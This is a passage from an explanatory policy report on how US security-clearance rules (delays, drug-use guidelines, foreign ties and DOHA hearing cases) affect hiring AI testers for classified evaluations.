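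Alerts can also delay people who are already cleared. Contractors told DCSA that employees with unresolved alerts often keep working in their current jobs but are delayed when they try to move to a new contract or a special access program. There is no reliable timeline for resolving an alert. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported in September that DCSA was collecting more information on the problem. An AI tester with a valid clearance could therefore be unavailable for months without appearing in any figure for clearance waiting times.

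### GAO's audit of the waiting times

In December 2025 GAO reported that most of the timing data it had checked was wrong. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the clearance system and collects data from more than 100 agencies. GAO selected seven of them, including DCSA, the Energy Department and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Together the seven are responsible for reporting on more than 90 percent of people with clearances.

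Agencies must meet 39 reporting requirements every quarter. The auditors chose eight, covering subjects such as waiting times, completed decisions and continuous vetting. They recalculated 305 statistics for April to June 2024 from the agencies' records of individual cases and compared the results with ODNI's figures. They found 118 of the statistics inaccurate and another 73 incomplete.

The data on waiting times were among the least accurate. Of 42 timeliness statistics, 36 (86 percent) were inaccurate, and 14 of those were off by at least 20 percent. The adjudication data were better, but GAO still found 42 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete.

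One mistake by DCSA caused 30 of the 36 errors. ODNI had told agencies to remove the slowest 10% of cases by total time, then average each stage across the remaining cases. DCSA instead removed the slowest 10% separately for each stage. Suppose that of ten applicants, one had a slow start, another a slow investigation and a third a slow decision. ODNI's method would remove only one of these applicants. DCSA's method would remove the slow stage from all three cases, making every stage look faster than it was.

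DCSA's method, for example, put the General Services Administration's average time for the initiation stage at 28 days, when the correct figure was 36. The mistake also led ODNI to conclude wrongly that the Defense Department had met a target for contractors. DCSA used this method from fiscal year 2020 and corrected it for data from October 2024 onward.

As a result, some of the published trends are unreliable. The times for individual stages before October 2024 are too low, so part of any apparent slowdown between 2024 and 2025 may come from the correction. The rise in contractors' Top Secret waits from 227 to 243 days is also weak evidence of a slowdown, because the counting rule changed in between. The recent improvement in investigation times is more believable. Top Secret-level investigations took an average of 157 days in July–September 2025 and 67 days in April–June 2026, and both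 figures use the corrected method and leave out the slowest tenth.

GAO also found that ODNI started counting on the day an applicant submitted the form, which left out up to 15 days spent filling it in and correcting it. ODNI planned to include this time from fiscal year 2026, but Jones found no confirmation that the newer figures include it.

GAO did not choose the seven agencies in its audit at random, so the 86 percent is not an error rate for the whole government. The auditors also could not tell whether the agencies' own records were correct, and a wrong date in those records would have made the recalculated average wrong as well. GAO made four recommendations, including that ODNI set up a process for checking the data it receives. GAO's website lists all four as open.

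### The delayed computer system

Many of the planned improvements depend on a computer system called the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). The Defense Department began work on it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. DCSA paused the project in 2024 after missing several deadlines, and now aims to complete development by the end of fiscal year 2027. The government had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems by the end of fiscal year 2024 and, according to Czyz, expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

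A DCSA service can already approve simple cases without an adjudicator, and 39 agencies had adopted it by June 2026, against a target of 68. But the rules that the Performance Accountability Council describes cover Secret-level cases and moderate-risk public trust jobs, so the engineer with a Top Secret application would still have to wait for an adjudicator.

DCSA is also trying to use AI for small decisions within a case, which staff then review. A DCSA official spoke of cutting checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That may be true of some checks, but the full process still took more than six months on average for contractors that summer.

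### Starting work before the final decision

Many new employees can start work before the full investigation is finished. An agency can let them begin after a preliminary determination based on a clean questionnaire, fingerprints and a few quick record checks. From April to June 2026, these determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions, the category that includes Top Secret jobs, and 11 days for moderate-risk ones.

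The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people going through vetting can start work this way. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data in the most recent round. It also covers all kinds of government work, including many jobs that involve no secrets.

A preliminary determination lets a person start a job but not see classified information. An AI engineer who starts this way can do only unclassified work until a clearance comes through. This is useful for a team with plenty of unclassified work, but much less so for a team that hired the engineer to interpret classified results.

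In September 2026, the cybersecurity agency CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026). It is unclear how many of them would have worked on the classified cyber benchmark.

A person needs an interim clearance to see classified information before the final decision. DCSA can grant one to a contractor's employee if the early checks reveal no adverse information. An applicant who reports recent drug use will therefore probably have to wait for the full process. No agency publishes how long interim clearances take, and Jones warns employers not to use the average time for preliminary determinations as a substitute.

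An interim clearance also gives less access than a final one at the same level. The industrial security rules Jones summarizes would affect the main kinds of classified AI tests as follows.

| Classified AI test | Could a contractor's employee work on it with an interim clearance? |
|---|---|
| Chemistry or biology questions classified Secret | Yes |
| A Secret cyber test that may find unpatched software flaws | Yes, unless it involves communications security information |
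| Either of these tests at Top Secret level | Yes, with an interim Top Secret clearance and the same exception |
| A test that uses sensitive intelligence (SCI) | Only if the agency that controls the intelligence agrees |
| Questions on nuclear weapons design | Usually not. Someone with an interim Top Secret clearance who already has a final Secret clearance could see material up to Secret level |

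Interim clearances last for up to a year unless DCSA extends them. The average Top Secret case finishes within that time, but some of the slowest could take longer. DCSA can also withdraw an interim clearance if it later finds adverse information, and the employee cannot appeal. A testing team that relies on someone with an interim clearance could therefore lose that person mid-evaluation.

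## How past drug use is judged

Adjudicators can hold drug use against an applicant. Federal law bars anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. People who have stopped can still qualify, depending mainly on how recently and how often they used drugs and whether they were honest about it. Few people on record have lost a clearance over past use alone, but nobody has counted the AI researchers who never apply because of the rules.

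### How adjudicators weigh a case

SEAD 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), sets out thirteen guidelines, which cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. The Director of National Intelligence issued it as Security Executive Agent, the role responsible for clearance policy. Each guideline explains a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify an applicant and factors that may offset those conditions.

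Adjudicators apply a "whole-person concept", weighing all reliable information about someone, favorable and unfavorable, rather than adding up points. They consider how serious and how recent the conduct was, how often it happened, how old the person was, why they did it, what has changed since and whether it is likely to happen again. Someone who took mushrooms twice at 19 is therefore in a better position than someone who did the same at 34, a month before applying.

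Doubts still count against the applicant, and a problem under one guideline can be enough for a refusal.

The listed factors do not include an applicant's skills, so expertise in evaluating AI models does not help at this stage. However, an agency can grant a waiver despite a serious problem if the benefit of clearing the person "clearly outweighs any security concerns". It can also approve someone on conditions, such as additional monitoring. In principle, an agency could use either option for an AI specialist with rare skills and a troubling drug history, as long as the drug use has ended.

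### What Guideline H covers

Guideline H deals with drugs. It rests on two concerns: that drugs can impair people, and that someone who breaks drug laws may also break security rules. It covers illegal drugs, misused prescription drugs and other substances that people use to get high. Any of the following can disqualify an applicant:

- any misuse at all, even once
- a positive test for an illegal drug
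- illegal possession, which includes growing, buying and selling drugs or having drug paraphernalia
- a diagnosis of substance use disorder
- failure to complete a prescribed treatment program
- illegal use while holding a clearance or a sensitive position
- a stated intention to continue, or failure to commit convincingly to stopping

An applicant can offset these concerns in four ways. They can show that the use was so long ago, so rare or in such unusual circumstances that it is unlikely to recur and casts no doubt on their judgment now. They can also acknowledge the problem and establish a pattern of abstinence. The third way is open only to people who misused prescription drugs after a serious illness, and the fourth only to people who completed treatment with a good prognosis.

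Applicants can offer evidence of abstinence by showing that they have stopped seeing people who use drugs, or that they avoid the places where they used drugs themselves. This could be awkward for a researcher whose housemates or colleagues still use drugs. Applicants can also sign a statement promising to abstain and accepting that any future use is grounds for losing the clearance. They are often unsure how and when to provide this statement, according to ClearanceJobs' *How a Drug Involvement Statement of Intent Can Help Clearance Applicants* (2025).

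### The ban on current users

Adjudicators have no such discretion over current users. Under the Bond Amendment, a 2008 law codified at 50 U.S.C. 3343, agencies may not grant or renew a clearance for "an unlawful user of a controlled substance or an addict". The law, as published by FindLaw, covers federal employees, active military personnel and contractors' employees. The CIA's *Bond Amendment* guidance confirms that the drug ban applies to every clearance. The law's other bars, such as the one on people who have spent a year or more in prison, apply only to intelligence material, special access programs and nuclear weapons data. SEAD 4 also rules out waivers for current users, so an agency head could not make an exception for an indispensable AI expert who smokes marijuana on weekends.

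Deciding when someone stops being a current user is difficult, and SEAD 4 sets no number of days. In ClearanceJobs' *Marijuana and Clearance Suitability* (2022), clearance lawyer Bigley recommended 12 months of abstinence as the standard for applicants. An Energy Department case gives some idea of how officials apply the ban. According to the department's *PSH-25-0029* (2025), a man admitted in June 2024 that he had used cocaine twice between March and May of that year, and the department's security office cited the Bond Amendment against him. He had last used cocaine at most about three months before he admitted it.

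Agencies also differ in how far back they look. Applicants must report on the SF-86 any illegal drug use in the past seven years, and any use while holding a clearance, however long ago. An agency can set stricter rules for its own jobs. The FBI, for example, has required applicants to go a year without marijuana and ten years without most other illegal drugs. A researcher who took LSD four years ago could therefore be ineligible for an FBI job but might still get a clearance through a contractor.

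### Marijuana rules since 2021

Many states allow marijuana, but federal law still prohibits recreational use. In December 2021 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, issued a memorandum to clarify how adjudicators should treat marijuana use (Government Executive, 2022). Past use remained relevant but could no longer decide a clearance case by itself.

Under the memorandum, agencies were also to use discretion in judging investments in the cannabis industry, according to Marijuana Moment, a news site on cannabis policy. Knowingly buying shares in a marijuana grower or retailer can count against an applicant, but owning a diversified mutual fund that happens to hold such shares normally does not. This could matter to AI researchers who invest in startups.

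Since then the federal government has begun to loosen its classification of marijuana. Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, and Schedule I has the strictest controls. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved marijuana products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and medical marijuana products regulated under a state license, to Schedule III (Justice Department, 2026). In late October the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries, according to *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries* (Zimmermann, 2026).

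All other marijuana was still in Schedule I in early November. The DEA held hearings over the summer on whether to move it too. In October the judge refused to reopen them but allowed further briefs, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026), published by NORML, which campaigns for legalization. Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reported that the parties had filed their last briefs by November 6 and were waiting for the judge's recommendation.

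Even full rescheduling of marijuana would not help most users get a clearance. The Bond Amendment covers drugs in all five schedules, so a recreational user would still be using a controlled substance unlawfully. Patients who buy from a licensed medical dispensary have a better argument that their use is now lawful, but relying on that argument would be risky unless the government confirms that such use counts as lawful in clearance decisions.

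The wording of Guideline H does not yet reflect these changes. The Department of Energy's *PSH-26-0029* (2026), a case from April, still relied on the 2017 text and treated marijuana as a Schedule I drug. In September, Representatives Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, and Zachary Nunn, a Republican, introduced a bill to stop agencies from denying jobs or clearances over past marijuana use. The bill would also offer relief to people who have already lost opportunities (Angell, 2026, *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances*). Because it concerns past use, it would leave the ban on current users in place.

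### Psychedelics

Psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, have a following in the San Francisco Bay Area, where several leading AI companies are based. There are no reliable figures on how many AI researchers use them. LSD, psilocybin and MDMA are all Schedule I drugs. The 2021 memorandum on marijuana does not cover them, so adjudicators apply Guideline H without the memorandum's more lenient guidance.

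Using plant-based psychedelics is still a federal offense even in cities that tolerate it, such as Oakland, where the city council told police in 2019 to make enforcement a low priority. Under Guideline E, which covers personal conduct, adjudicators can also object to conduct that was legal in the country where it took place but is illegal in the United States, if it leaves the person open to blackmail or other pressure. A legal psilocybin retreat in the Netherlands could therefore come up in a clearance case.

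Doctors can prescribe ketamine, so taking it as directed is not drug misuse under Guideline H, but taking it recreationally is.

### Why hiding drug use is often worse

Lying about drug use can lead to a clearance being denied when the drug use alone might not have. Under Guideline E, refusing to give "full, frank, and truthful answers" to investigators will normally lead to an unfavorable decision. Deliberately leaving drug use off the form is a separate ground for disqualification.

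Clearance holders have to report their own foreign contacts and security mistakes, often when nobody else would find out. An applicant who lies about past drug use gives the government a reason to doubt those later reports. The lie is also more recent than the drug use, and anyone who knows about it could use it to pressure the applicant.

Applicants can recover from an omission if they correct it promptly, before anyone confronts them about it. It also helps if a lawyer or security officer wrongly advised them to leave something out. OPM warns in the SF-86 instructions that people who withhold information can lose a job or be prosecuted. But the government also promises on the form not to use truthful answers about drug use as evidence against the applicant in a criminal case.

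Drug use is also judged more seriously if it happens after a person signs the SF-86, because by then they know the rules, whereas someone who used drugs in college may not have expected to need a clearance. The 2021 memorandum encouraged agencies to tell applicants to stop using marijuana once they sign the form. Use while holding a clearance is more serious still, because it breaks a condition of the person's existing access.

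In one case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), whose judges decide contested cases involving contractors' employees, a former airman had tested positive for cocaine, MDMA and a related drug in August 2024 while he held a clearance. The government made separate allegations about the drug use, the failed test and his holding a clearance at the time, and it also cited the guideline on criminal conduct.

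The table applies these rules to some invented applicants. The outcomes are inferences and assume that nothing else in the person's background causes concern.

| Applicant's history | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Smokes marijuana on weekends, legally under California law | Refused while the use continues, with no waiver possible |
| Smoked marijuana in graduate school, stopped three years ago and reported it | Probably approved |
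| Took LSD four times, most recently 18 months ago, and reported it | Uncertain, and dependent on whether the adjudicator believes it is over |
| Took LSD as above but deliberately left it off the form | Probably refused |
| Took MDMA once while holding a clearance | At serious risk of losing the clearance |
| Takes prescribed ketamine as directed | No problem under Guideline H |

### What happens when a case reaches a judge

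If DCSA cannot approve a contractor's employee, it sends a statement of reasons, and the applicant can take the case to a DOHA judge. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01393* (Ross, 2026), the applicant applied in May 2025 and almost nine months later received a statement citing drug use and personal conduct. He had no lawyer and asked for a decision on the written record, so the judge never heard him testify. The judge denied the clearance on both grounds in June 2026.

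Applicants who are honest about past drug use can still be refused a clearance. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02410*, DOHA judge Hogan (2025) found that the applicant had not intentionally falsified his form but still refused him because of his drug use. Another DOHA judge, Borgstrom (2026), refused a woman in June 2026 because she had not done enough to offset her drug use, although the evidence did not show that she had deliberately hidden it.

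To win, applicants like these would have needed convincing evidence of a mitigating condition under Guideline H, such as a long period of abstinence. Published decisions make the system look harsher than it is, because DCSA approves the easier cases before they reach a judge.

In these disputes, Hogan's applicant waited more than 17 months from application to decision and Ross's waited more than 13, both well above the contractor averages. An AI tester who wins such a case could still miss the project they were hired for.

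### How many people the drug rules keep out

No official overall denial rate exists for clearances. The closest recent figures come from DCSA, which decided 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and denied or revoked 1,810 clearances, or about one for every 460 cases. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a review on a recruitment site, cautions that the total mixes different kinds of cases and gives only an order of magnitude. In fiscal 2015, the last year with figures for named agencies, denial rates ranged from zero to 8.5 percent across seven agencies.

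Drugs account for only some clearance denials. Of 486 contractors' employees denied clearances in 2017, 378 had financial problems among the reasons, so at most 108, or 22 percent, could have been denied for drugs without any financial issue. In 2023, financial issues again outnumbered all others combined, although drug cases had risen for two years, according to ClearanceJobs' *Top Causes of Clearance Denial and Revocation in 2023* (2024).

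In its review of denials in 2025, ClearanceJobs found that the number of drug cases had held steady and that most involved marijuana. Usually the applicant had failed to disclose the drug use or had said they intended to continue. An AI researcher who has stopped using marijuana and reported the past use is therefore unlikely to be denied a clearance for that reason alone.

Clearance denial figures leave out everyone who never applied. Suppose a testing center approaches 20 researchers. Two turn the job down because they won't give up marijuana, and the other 18 all get clearances. The denial rate is zero, even though the center lost a tenth of its candidates because of the drug rules. The figures also leave out people whom an agency rejects under its own hiring rules before the clearance process begins.

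There is little evidence about the people who stay away from cleared work. In *Updating Personnel Vetting and Security Clearance Guidelines for Future Generations* (2021), a study for the research organization RAND, Posard, Ellinger and colleagues warned that the government could struggle to recruit and keep younger people in jobs that need vetting. They cited some evidence that millennials may expect different things from government work than older people do. ClearanceJobs' *RAND Suggests Digital Personal Conduct as a New Adjudicative Criteria* (2021) summarized the study as a warning that policies from the 1940s make it harder for young people to get cleared work. The study was about generations in general and did not measure how many AI researchers the drug rules deter.

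*Needing Younger Workers, Federal Officials Relax Rules on Past Drug Use* quotes Raskin's argument that the government should not be "disqualifying half of the population" over marijuana. That figure is closer to the share of people who have tried the drug than to the share the rules exclude, since past use does not automatically disqualify someone from a clearance. Still, people who believe it does may never apply. The Institute for Law & AI discussed drug standards in its interviews about recruiting outside specialists, but interviews cannot show how common the problem is.

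A useful survey would ask AI safety researchers whether they had turned down cleared work because of the drug rules, and whether they knew what the rules were. It would also have to separate the drug rules from other reasons for declining, such as lower pay or a move to Washington. If many of those who decline wrongly think that one use years ago disqualifies them, agencies could recruit some of them by explaining the rules better. Agencies could not recruit researchers who want to keep using drugs unless Congress changed the law.

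### Whether the rules make the country safer

Supporters of the rules point to the danger, listed in Government Executive, that people under the influence will reveal secrets by accident, take other risks or become dependent on drugs. An AI tester with access to questions about nuclear weapons could do serious damage in any of these ways.

Most of these risks come from current use, so they are much weaker grounds for refusing someone who stopped years ago. Alcohol can also cause indiscretion and dependence, but adjudicators object only to excessive or harmful drinking. The drug rules may create some of the blackmail risk they are meant to reduce, because people who fear losing a clearance have a reason to keep their drug use secret.

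The better argument for the rules is that drug use, unlike drinking, breaks the law, and someone who ignores a drug law because it seems foolish might treat a tedious security rule the same way. Past marijuana use is doubtful evidence of that attitude, since many people used it openly where state law allowed it. Continuing to use it after being explicitly told to stop is better evidence, because by then the person knows that the job depends on stopping.

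## Foreign relatives, contacts and funding

Unlike drug use, a parent's country of residence is largely outside an applicant's control. In July 2026 a judge refused a clearance to an engineer because his retired parents lived in China and he was in touch with them every week, although nobody questioned his loyalty. Naturalized citizens meet the citizenship requirement, but many still have family, former classmates and co-authors abroad, and adjudicators have to decide how much those ties matter.

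### What raises a concern

Three of the thirteen guidelines in SEAD 4 deal mainly with outside ties of this kind: Guideline B (foreign influence), Guideline C (foreign preference) and Guideline L (outside activities). The Department of Energy uses the same guidelines for its own clearances, so they also apply at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

Guideline B addresses the risk that applicants might want to help a foreign person or government, or that someone might pressure them through people they care about. Contact with a relative, friend or professional associate abroad is a problem only if it creates a "heightened risk" of either, meaning more risk than comes with having any relative who lives under a foreign government. A housemate of any citizenship can raise the same concern, as can a large investment in a foreign country or a foreign-owned business.

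Applicants can address concerns about a foreign relative or contact by showing that the relationship is unlikely to force them to choose between that person's interests and those of the United States. They can also show that their ties to the United States are so deep that they would clearly put U.S. interests first. Casual, infrequent contacts and small or routine investments matter less.

Guideline L covers paid or volunteer work that could conflict with a person's security duties. This includes work for a foreign government, company or citizen, and for any organization, even an American one, that publishes on defense, foreign affairs or protected technology. An unpaid fellowship at a think tank that writes about AI and national security could therefore raise a concern in a clearance case. Applicants can usually resolve it by quitting the position.

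### Dual citizenship

Until June 2017, a US citizen could lose a clearance for exercising the rights of a foreign citizenship, for example by keeping a foreign passport. ClearanceJobs (2017) called the end of that rule the only major change in the new guidelines. Holding or using a second citizenship no longer disqualifies anyone by itself. The government has to show a conflict with US interests or an attempt to hide something.

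Dual citizens have to disclose their foreign passports and use their American passports to enter and leave the United States. Applying for another citizenship or taking a job with a foreign government can raise a concern under Guideline C.

China and India do not allow dual citizenship, so researchers from the two largest sources of foreign PhDs lose their old citizenship when they naturalize. Guideline C (foreign preference) therefore matters more to someone from France or Canada, which allow it. Passing Guideline C does not help an applicant much under Guideline B (foreign influence). In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, Foreman (2026) found nothing disqualifying under Guideline C but still refused the clearance under Guideline B.

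### How the country changes the burden of proof

Once the US government has shown a heightened risk, the applicant has to prove that the risk is acceptable. How hard this is depends largely on the country. DOHA judges consider whether the country's government is authoritarian, respects human rights and spies on the United States, and whether the relatives depend on that government. Harvey (2026) explains in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093* that applicants with family in a hostile country have a "very heavy burden". A country can count as hostile without military conflict if its policies consistently threaten US national security. DOHA's Appeal Board has applied this standard to China and Russia.

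Ties to India are not treated this way. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00268*, Hyams (2026) approved a clearance for a senior manager at a contractor whose parents and parents-in-law lived in India, where he and his wife also owned property worth about $375,000. Government lawyers pointed to terrorism in some Indian regions and to prosecutions for industrial espionage. But Hyams noted that India is a democracy and a defense partner, that none of the relatives had worked for its government, and that the couple had about $5 million in the United States.

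The manager's history also shows how the delays add up. He finished an American master's degree in 2005, got a green card in 2019 and became a citizen in June 2024. He applied for a clearance the next month and received it in May 2026, 21 years after his degree.

Taiwan is harder to classify, because it is friendly to the United States but under threat from China. Foreman (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 23-02826*, approved a clearance for a Taiwanese-born linguist who sent her destitute father money every month. China's hostility to Taiwan and her sense of duty to her father were enough to create a heightened risk, but she won because of her close ties to her husband's American family and her poor relationship with her own, which she described as "toxic". In February 2026 the Appeal Board took a clearance away from another applicant with parents in Taiwan, citing his regular calls and visits as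 evidence that they were close. Judging by these two cases, a poor relationship with parents in Taiwan helps an applicant.

### An engineer with parents in China

Harvey's applicant was a 44-year-old mechanical engineer who came to the United States as a student in 2006 and finished a doctorate there in 2010. He became a citizen in 2022. His wife and three daughters were also citizens, and he owned a home in the United States and nothing in China. A defense contractor hired him in June 2024, and his supervisor ranked him among its top employees.

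His mother had worked at the front desk of a local hospital. His father, a former clerk in a Chinese government agency, had retired in 2007 because of disability and was in poor health after a stroke. The engineer called or texted them once or twice a week, mostly about food, health and family news, and did not discuss his work. He had visited China four times since 2018.

Harvey accepted nearly all of this and still refused the clearance. He reasoned that Chinese officials could threaten the parents, or stop any pension they received, to make their son hand over secrets. The parents' obscurity did not help, because the Appeal Board does not treat obscurity as protection. The engineer could not call the contact infrequent either, because the Board has counted a call every two or three months as frequent. Harvey stressed that he was not judging the man's loyalty.

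The engineer's parents-in-law had moved to the United States, become permanent residents and gone to live with his wife and daughters, so Harvey found in his favor on both of them.

### A professor with Chinese business partners

A month earlier, Hale (2026) had approved an electronics researcher with much more extensive foreign dealings (*ISCR Case No. 25-00122*). The researcher, a Spanish-born professor at a leading American technology university, had been a US citizen since 2014. He had founded two American companies with former doctoral students who were Chinese nationals. He had also advised two Spanish companies that received public money and sat on advisory boards for Spanish government research institutes. He kept his Spanish passport, saw his parents in Spain about twice a year and had attended conferences in China.

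By the time of the decision, most of these ties had weakened. One former student had left the first company. The other had cut the professor's stake in the second from 30 to 5 percent. At his hearing, the professor offered to leave one of the Spanish boards, and he resigned from two on April 1, 2026, less than two weeks later. Hale credited him for this and for disclosing his outside work to his university and the government. Hale wrote that the professor had cut off all contact with the former students, although he had met one of them for lunch in December.

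The professor had no relatives in China whom anyone could threaten, and Hale treated Spain as a low risk. The professor could also give up the ties that worried the government, but the engineer could not. The Appeal Board has held that calling one's family less often to win a clearance deserves little credit, because the relationship has not changed.

A third case follows the same pattern. In *ISCR Case No. 24-01091*, Harvey (2025) considered a Syrian-born policy adviser who had worked at a NATO country's embassy in the United Arab Emirates. She had quit that job, so he had no remaining concern under Guideline L. But he refused her a clearance under Guideline B, where his concerns included her parents and sister in Syria.

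### What this means for an AI researcher

None of these decisions concerns an AI researcher, so we are partly inferring how these rules would apply to one who has just become a US citizen and wants to test models for a government contractor.

The parents would probably matter most. If they live in Hyderabad, the researcher has a good chance of approval, perhaps after a long delay. If they live in Shanghai and the family is close, the engineer's case is a bad sign. The government's summary of China in that case lists AI among Beijing's priority technologies and describes a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. An adjudicator would probably think that an AI tester interests Chinese intelligence at least as much as a mechanical engineer does.

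Co-authors count as professional associates under Guideline B. A researcher should be able to explain easily a paper written by email three years ago with someone in Beijing they have barely spoken to since. A former adviser who has become a close friend and still works with the researcher every week would be harder to explain, especially if the adviser's laboratory depends on the Chinese government. Attending international conferences is normal in the field, and Hale did not hold the professor's trips against him.

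Foreign research funding is a concern because the researcher may owe something in return. A European grant that has ended and that the researcher reported should cause little trouble. Taking part in a Chinese government recruitment program would be much more serious, since US officials list talent recruitment among the ways China acquires technology. Hiding either would also raise doubts about the researcher's honesty.

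Many AI companies have foreign investors, but working for such a company should not usually count against an ordinary employee. Guideline B covers substantial interests in foreign-owned or foreign-operated businesses, and a minority investment by a foreign fund does not make an American company foreign-owned. A researcher with a large shareholding in a foreign-controlled startup would face closer scrutiny and might have to sell the shares.

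### Reporting travel and contacts

People who get a clearance must then keep the government informed under a companion directive, SEAD 3. Jones (2017), in *Employees, contractors must now report all foreign travel, other activities*, told Defense Logistics Agency staff that they must report all unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts. The directive's wording on contacts is narrower. According to *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, from the job site ClearedJobs.Net, cleared people must report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact in which they exchange personal information. They do not have to report casual public contact.

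A cleared AI tester who flies to a conference in Vienna on unofficial travel has to report the trip. The tester would not have to report answering a stranger's question after a talk, but would probably have to report a dinner where they and a foreign researcher talked about their families and agreed to stay in touch. Dual citizens follow the same rules, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence advises that they need to report only what is new since their last investigation.

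The rules reached contractors in February 2021. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* states that they affected more than a million people at 12,000 cleared sites, and acknowledges that reporting every trip individually burdened those people and their security staff.

Reports of foreign contacts depend on the honesty of the person filing them. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) describes Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer and contractor with a TS/SCI clearance, who met a Chinese graduate student at a defense conference in Hawaii in 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information, including details of nuclear war plans. He listed her on his disclosure forms under a masculine version of her name. He pleaded guilty and received a sentence of more than seven years.

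### How long these cases take

No agency publishes an average waiting time for applicants with foreign ties, but the dates in the hearing decisions show very long waits.

| Case | Main foreign ties | Days from application to statement of reasons | Days from application to decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale, 2026 | Chinese business partners, Spanish advisory boards | 738 | 1,060 | Approved |
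| Foreman, 2025 | Father and other relatives in Taiwan | 504 | 1,016 | Approved |
| Hyams, 2026 | Parents, in-laws and property in India | 269 | 653 | Approved |
| Harvey, 2025 | Parents and sister in Syria | 363 | 727 | Refused |
| Harvey, 2026 | Parents in China | 310 | 565 | Refused |

The three successful applicants waited an average of about 910 days, compared with an average of 243 days for contractors' first Top Secret clearances in summer 2026. The comparison exaggerates the effect of foreign ties, because DCSA may approve many people with relatives abroad much sooner, without a hearing. But it gives an idea of the delay an employer risks by sponsoring someone whose case might be contested.

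Some of the delay had little to do with foreign relatives. In the Taiwanese linguist's case, the government's lawyer was ready in June 2024, but no judge had the case until February 2025. Borgstrom mentions in another decision that the government shutdown put all the judges on furlough from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The professor's two-year wait for a statement of reasons came before any of this, and his dealings with seven companies, boards and committees must have taken investigators some time to review.

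The government can appeal a judge's decision to grant a clearance. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Appeal Board Decision* (2026) of February 9, the applicant received a statement of reasons in March 2023, but the judge did not grant the clearance until December 2025. The case then went to the Board.

### Who has spied

The best long-run evidence on American spies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Defense Department body that has studied them since the 1980s. Herbig's report, the fourth in its series, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. She drew mainly on public sources and grouped people by the year their offenses began. Her figures for the share of people with foreign ties are minimums, because she often could not find out whether a person had any.

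| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Naturalized citizens | 21% | 16% | 34% |
| Known to have foreign relatives | 53% | 24% | 46% |
| Known to have foreign business or professional connections | 18% | 19% | 58% |
| Divided loyalty among their motives | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Held no clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |

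Supporters of Guideline B can point to the last column. Naturalized citizens make up less than a tenth of adult citizens but were a third of the recent offenders. Many of the offenders had ties abroad, and nearly half acted at least partly out of loyalty to another country or cause. The center's previous report, from 2008, found a similar pattern. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* quoted Joel Brenner, a senior counterintelligence official, as saying that the country had not seen dual loyalty on such a scale since the Revolution.

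The same figures give critics some support. Two-thirds of the recent offenders were born in the United States, as were 13 of the 30 who acted from divided loyalty. Forty-three percent had no clearance when they began, so denying more clearances would not have stopped them directly, though some relied on an accomplice who had one.

Herbig's findings on coercion are the hardest to reconcile with the decision against the engineer, which rested on the danger that China would threaten his parents. Coercion was among the motives of seven people who began spying before 1980, and of no more than two in either later period. Nobody who began after 1979 spied mainly because of it. Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Iron Curtain, which had trapped the relatives of people in the West, and to the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which made blackmail harder. It may instead be that the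 clearance system had already turned away the people whom a foreign government could most easily threaten, but the data cannot distinguish this explanation from Herbig's.

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) gives a larger count, which leaves out the Cold War but includes the theft of business secrets. Of the 1,485 people it lists as having spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019, 890 (60 percent) were born abroad, though immigrants were never more than about 14 percent of the population. Many of the 890 may have been non-citizens, who could not have held a clearance.

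Spying was also very rare. The Cato Institute, which published the study, put the annual chance that a native-born American spied and was identified at about one in 13.1 million. Even ten times that rate would be below one in a million.

### The Manhattan Project and a Google engineer

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a secret American program that relied on foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen, and so an enemy national, when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Hans Bethe, who had left Germany in 1933 and become a US citizen in 1941, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Today's citizenship rule would have excluded Fermi, and Guideline B would have complicated clearance for anyone with close family under Nazi rule.

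It would also have caused problems for Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team and gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Fuchs had become a British citizen in 1942, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. He is the obvious example for supporters of strict rules, because his case shows how much damage one well-placed scientist can do.

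Klaus Fuchs spied because he was a Communist, so a closer look at his politics would have been more useful than questions about his family. Investigators who asked about his relatives in Germany would have worried about pressure from the Nazis, whom he hated. British security officers had an old German report that he was a Communist, but they discounted it.

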